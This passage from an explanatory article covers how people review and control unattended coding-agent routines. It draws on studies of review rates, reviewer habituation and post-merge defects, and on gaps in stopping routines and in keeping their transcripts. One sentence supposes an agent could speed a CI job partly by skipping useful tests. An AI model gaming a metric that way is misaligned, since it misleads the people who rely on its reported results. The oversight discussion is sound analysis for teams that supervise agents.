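Cherny was describing a way of working rather than a measured trial, and he was doing so in a promotional setting. But Anthropic seems to rely heavily on the tool. According to AI Engineer, which runs a conference for developers, Anthropic's Cat Wu said an internal version of Claude Tag lands 65% of the pull requests on her product engineering team. That figure doesn't show how closely anyone read them.

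Ramp has its own agent, Inspect, and automations now start more Inspect sessions than people do. Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, described a way to check code without reading it. After Claude wrote a large piece of software for Ramp's testing system, Ramp ran it for a few weeks in shadow, meaning alongside the existing version without replacing it, which let Sengottuvelu compare the two on real work. He looks for projects like this, where a bug could do only limited damage.

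This is a sound way to review a result if the comparison measures everything that matters. In another of Cherny's examples, Claude cut the median time of a CI job from about 18 minutes to 6. It used a routine to come back a day after a change and collect production data, and at the end it showed Cherny a chart. The chart is good evidence that the job got faster, but someone would have to check separately whether some of the gain came from skipping useful tests.

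### How closely people review agents' pull requests

Several studies have examined what happens to agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without it.

Project maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours for Claude Code pull requests and 1.04 hours for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. About 55% of the merged Claude Code pull requests were accepted without revision, compared with 58.5% of the others. Maintainers closed most of the rejected pull requests without giving a reason.

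A merge doesn't prove that anybody reviewed the code, though. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public collection that several of these studies use. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

Those figures are less bad than they sound, because agents were especially active in projects with little review. Counts published by Duma and colleagues imply that, in projects with both agent and human pull requests, people participated in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as "fix this," compared with fewer than 2% on human pull requests.

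Review has also become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

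Holloran is in this position, having set up the agents and being their only reviewer. This still counts as some review, because Holloran didn't write the code and can read it fresh. But anyone who wrote the instructions may miss in review what they missed when writing them.

People who review many agent pull requests may not review them carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything.

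Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers relaxed out of habit, because people who approved more also tended to comment less. But they had no measure of code quality, so they cannot rule out that the agents improved and needed less scrutiny. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so time to merge is a poor measure of how thorough a review was, because most of it can be time in a queue. A quick merge like Holloran's still limits how long the reading can have taken.

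### Defects found after the merge

Three studies from 2026 followed agents' code after people had merged it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett) looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem the first one had introduced, checking candidates by hand and with a model that had been tested against human judgments. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan) counted reverts, which undo earlier changes. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller) traced individual lines of code in 182 projects to see which later changes replaced them and why.

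| Study | Code covered | Measure | Agents | People |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests merged by June 2025, five agents | Fixed within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Kraishan | Claude Code pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Reverted within 90 days | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Changes merged from May 2025 to May 2026, several agents | Rate of corrective changes | 46% higher | Baseline |

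The comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues holds within projects, where agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Kraishan's apparently contradictory result rests on only 267 merged Claude Code pull requests, and the true odds of a revert could be anywhere from 40% lower to 36% higher than for human ones. The two studies also measure different outcomes, fixes and reverts, and agents' code might need small repairs more often without being bad enough to revert.

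Xia and Miller, who have the most recent data, found that lines written by agents and by humans changed at similar rates overall, but that more of the changes to agents' lines were corrections. Agents' code also had about 6% more maintenance for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's merges that went unreviewed. This is some evidence that review is worth the effort, but it doesn't prove that review prevented the defects, because projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. The effect is weak, which is roughly what we would expect if reviews were hurried.

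Large pull requests are a particular problem. In Kraishan's sample, Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, against 52 for people's, and waited longest for a first human review, at 12.6 hours. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which ran automatic quality checks on 1,210 merged bug fixes, found that differences between agents in the number of new issues largely disappeared after accounting for the size of the change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that almost nothing visible at merge time predicted later fixes, except that pull requests with many commits needed more. A routine's owner can ask in the prompt for small pull requests that each do one thing.

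None of these studies separates unattended agents from attended ones. Watanabe and colleagues identified pull requests by a line that Claude Code adds to the description whether or not a developer is watching. AIDev includes agents that work alone in the cloud, but a person generally assigned them the task. Most of the code also predates routines and comes from much weaker models. Ogenrwot and colleagues suggest that future work compare review outcomes for agents that CI started with those for agents that people used interactively. Until someone does that, a team learns more from its own record of repairs to routines' code than from these averages.

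### Who controls a routine, and who answers for it

Pull request review covers only changes that reach a reviewer, so an organization also needs some control over the routines themselves. Anthropic doesn't let teammates share a routine, so only its owner manages it from day to day.

On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can switch routines off for the whole organization, which stops existing ones and prevents new ones. Enterprise organizations that use custom roles can also limit routines to people whose role includes the permission. Neither control limits what a particular routine does. They also presumably don't apply to an employee who runs routines on a personal subscription, so the organization also has to control which accounts can access its repositories.

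Each run leaves a transcript that is far more detailed than any record of a colleague's manual work. However, users can delete a run's session like any other, so the person whose routine caused a problem can also delete the fullest record of it. A team that needs an audit trail should keep its own copy of anything important, for example in the pull request or the issue tracker.

Suppose the developer who owns the shop's issue-sorting routine goes on vacation, and on the second night Claude starts assigning every checkout bug to the wrong team. The routine keeps running while its owner is away. Colleagues can correct the assignments each morning, but they can't open the routine to edit its prompt or turn it off. They could ask an administrator to switch off routines, which would stop everyone else's too, or have the developer's access to Linear removed, which would also lock the developer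 out.

An absence matters much less when the output is a pull request. If Holloran went away, finished changes would pile up unmerged and the main code would stay the same. A routine whose actions take effect immediately needs a second person who can stop it.

It is less clear what happens after an owner leaves the company. The closest rules that Anthropic documents for routines are the ones for a paused subscription and a lapsed GitHub connection. Neither rule clearly covers a former employee whose GitHub connection still works but no longer has access to the company's code. The documentation for routines also leaves these questions open:

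- whether removing someone from the organization stops that person's routines, or only prevents new ones;
- whether withdrawing the role permission stops routines that already exist;
- whether an administrator can see a list of members' routines or transfer one to a colleague;
- who can read the transcripts once the owner's account is closed.

Anthropic may handle all of these sensibly, but a company should find out how before an employee's last day. It can ask employees to turn off their routines before they leave, and have a colleague recreate the useful ones. The colleague's version will act under a different name, with different connectors and a new API token, so someone has to update any program that called the original.

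According to research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. Chad Kunsman of Gusto told Vorwerck that with auto mode, "you're still responsible for what happens." In practice, the reviewer of a merged pull request shares that responsibility, because they had a chance to reject it. But nobody reviews a message that Claude posts at 2 a.m., so only the owner is responsible for it, and the owner may not know about it until someone complains.

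A shared list of routines would cover most of this. Each entry would give the owner, a deputy, the prompt, the triggers, and the quickest way to stop the routine without the owner's help. Running important routines from a team's bot account would also let them continue if an employee left. The list would still need to name a person for each of those routines, because a bot account can't be held responsible for a mistake.
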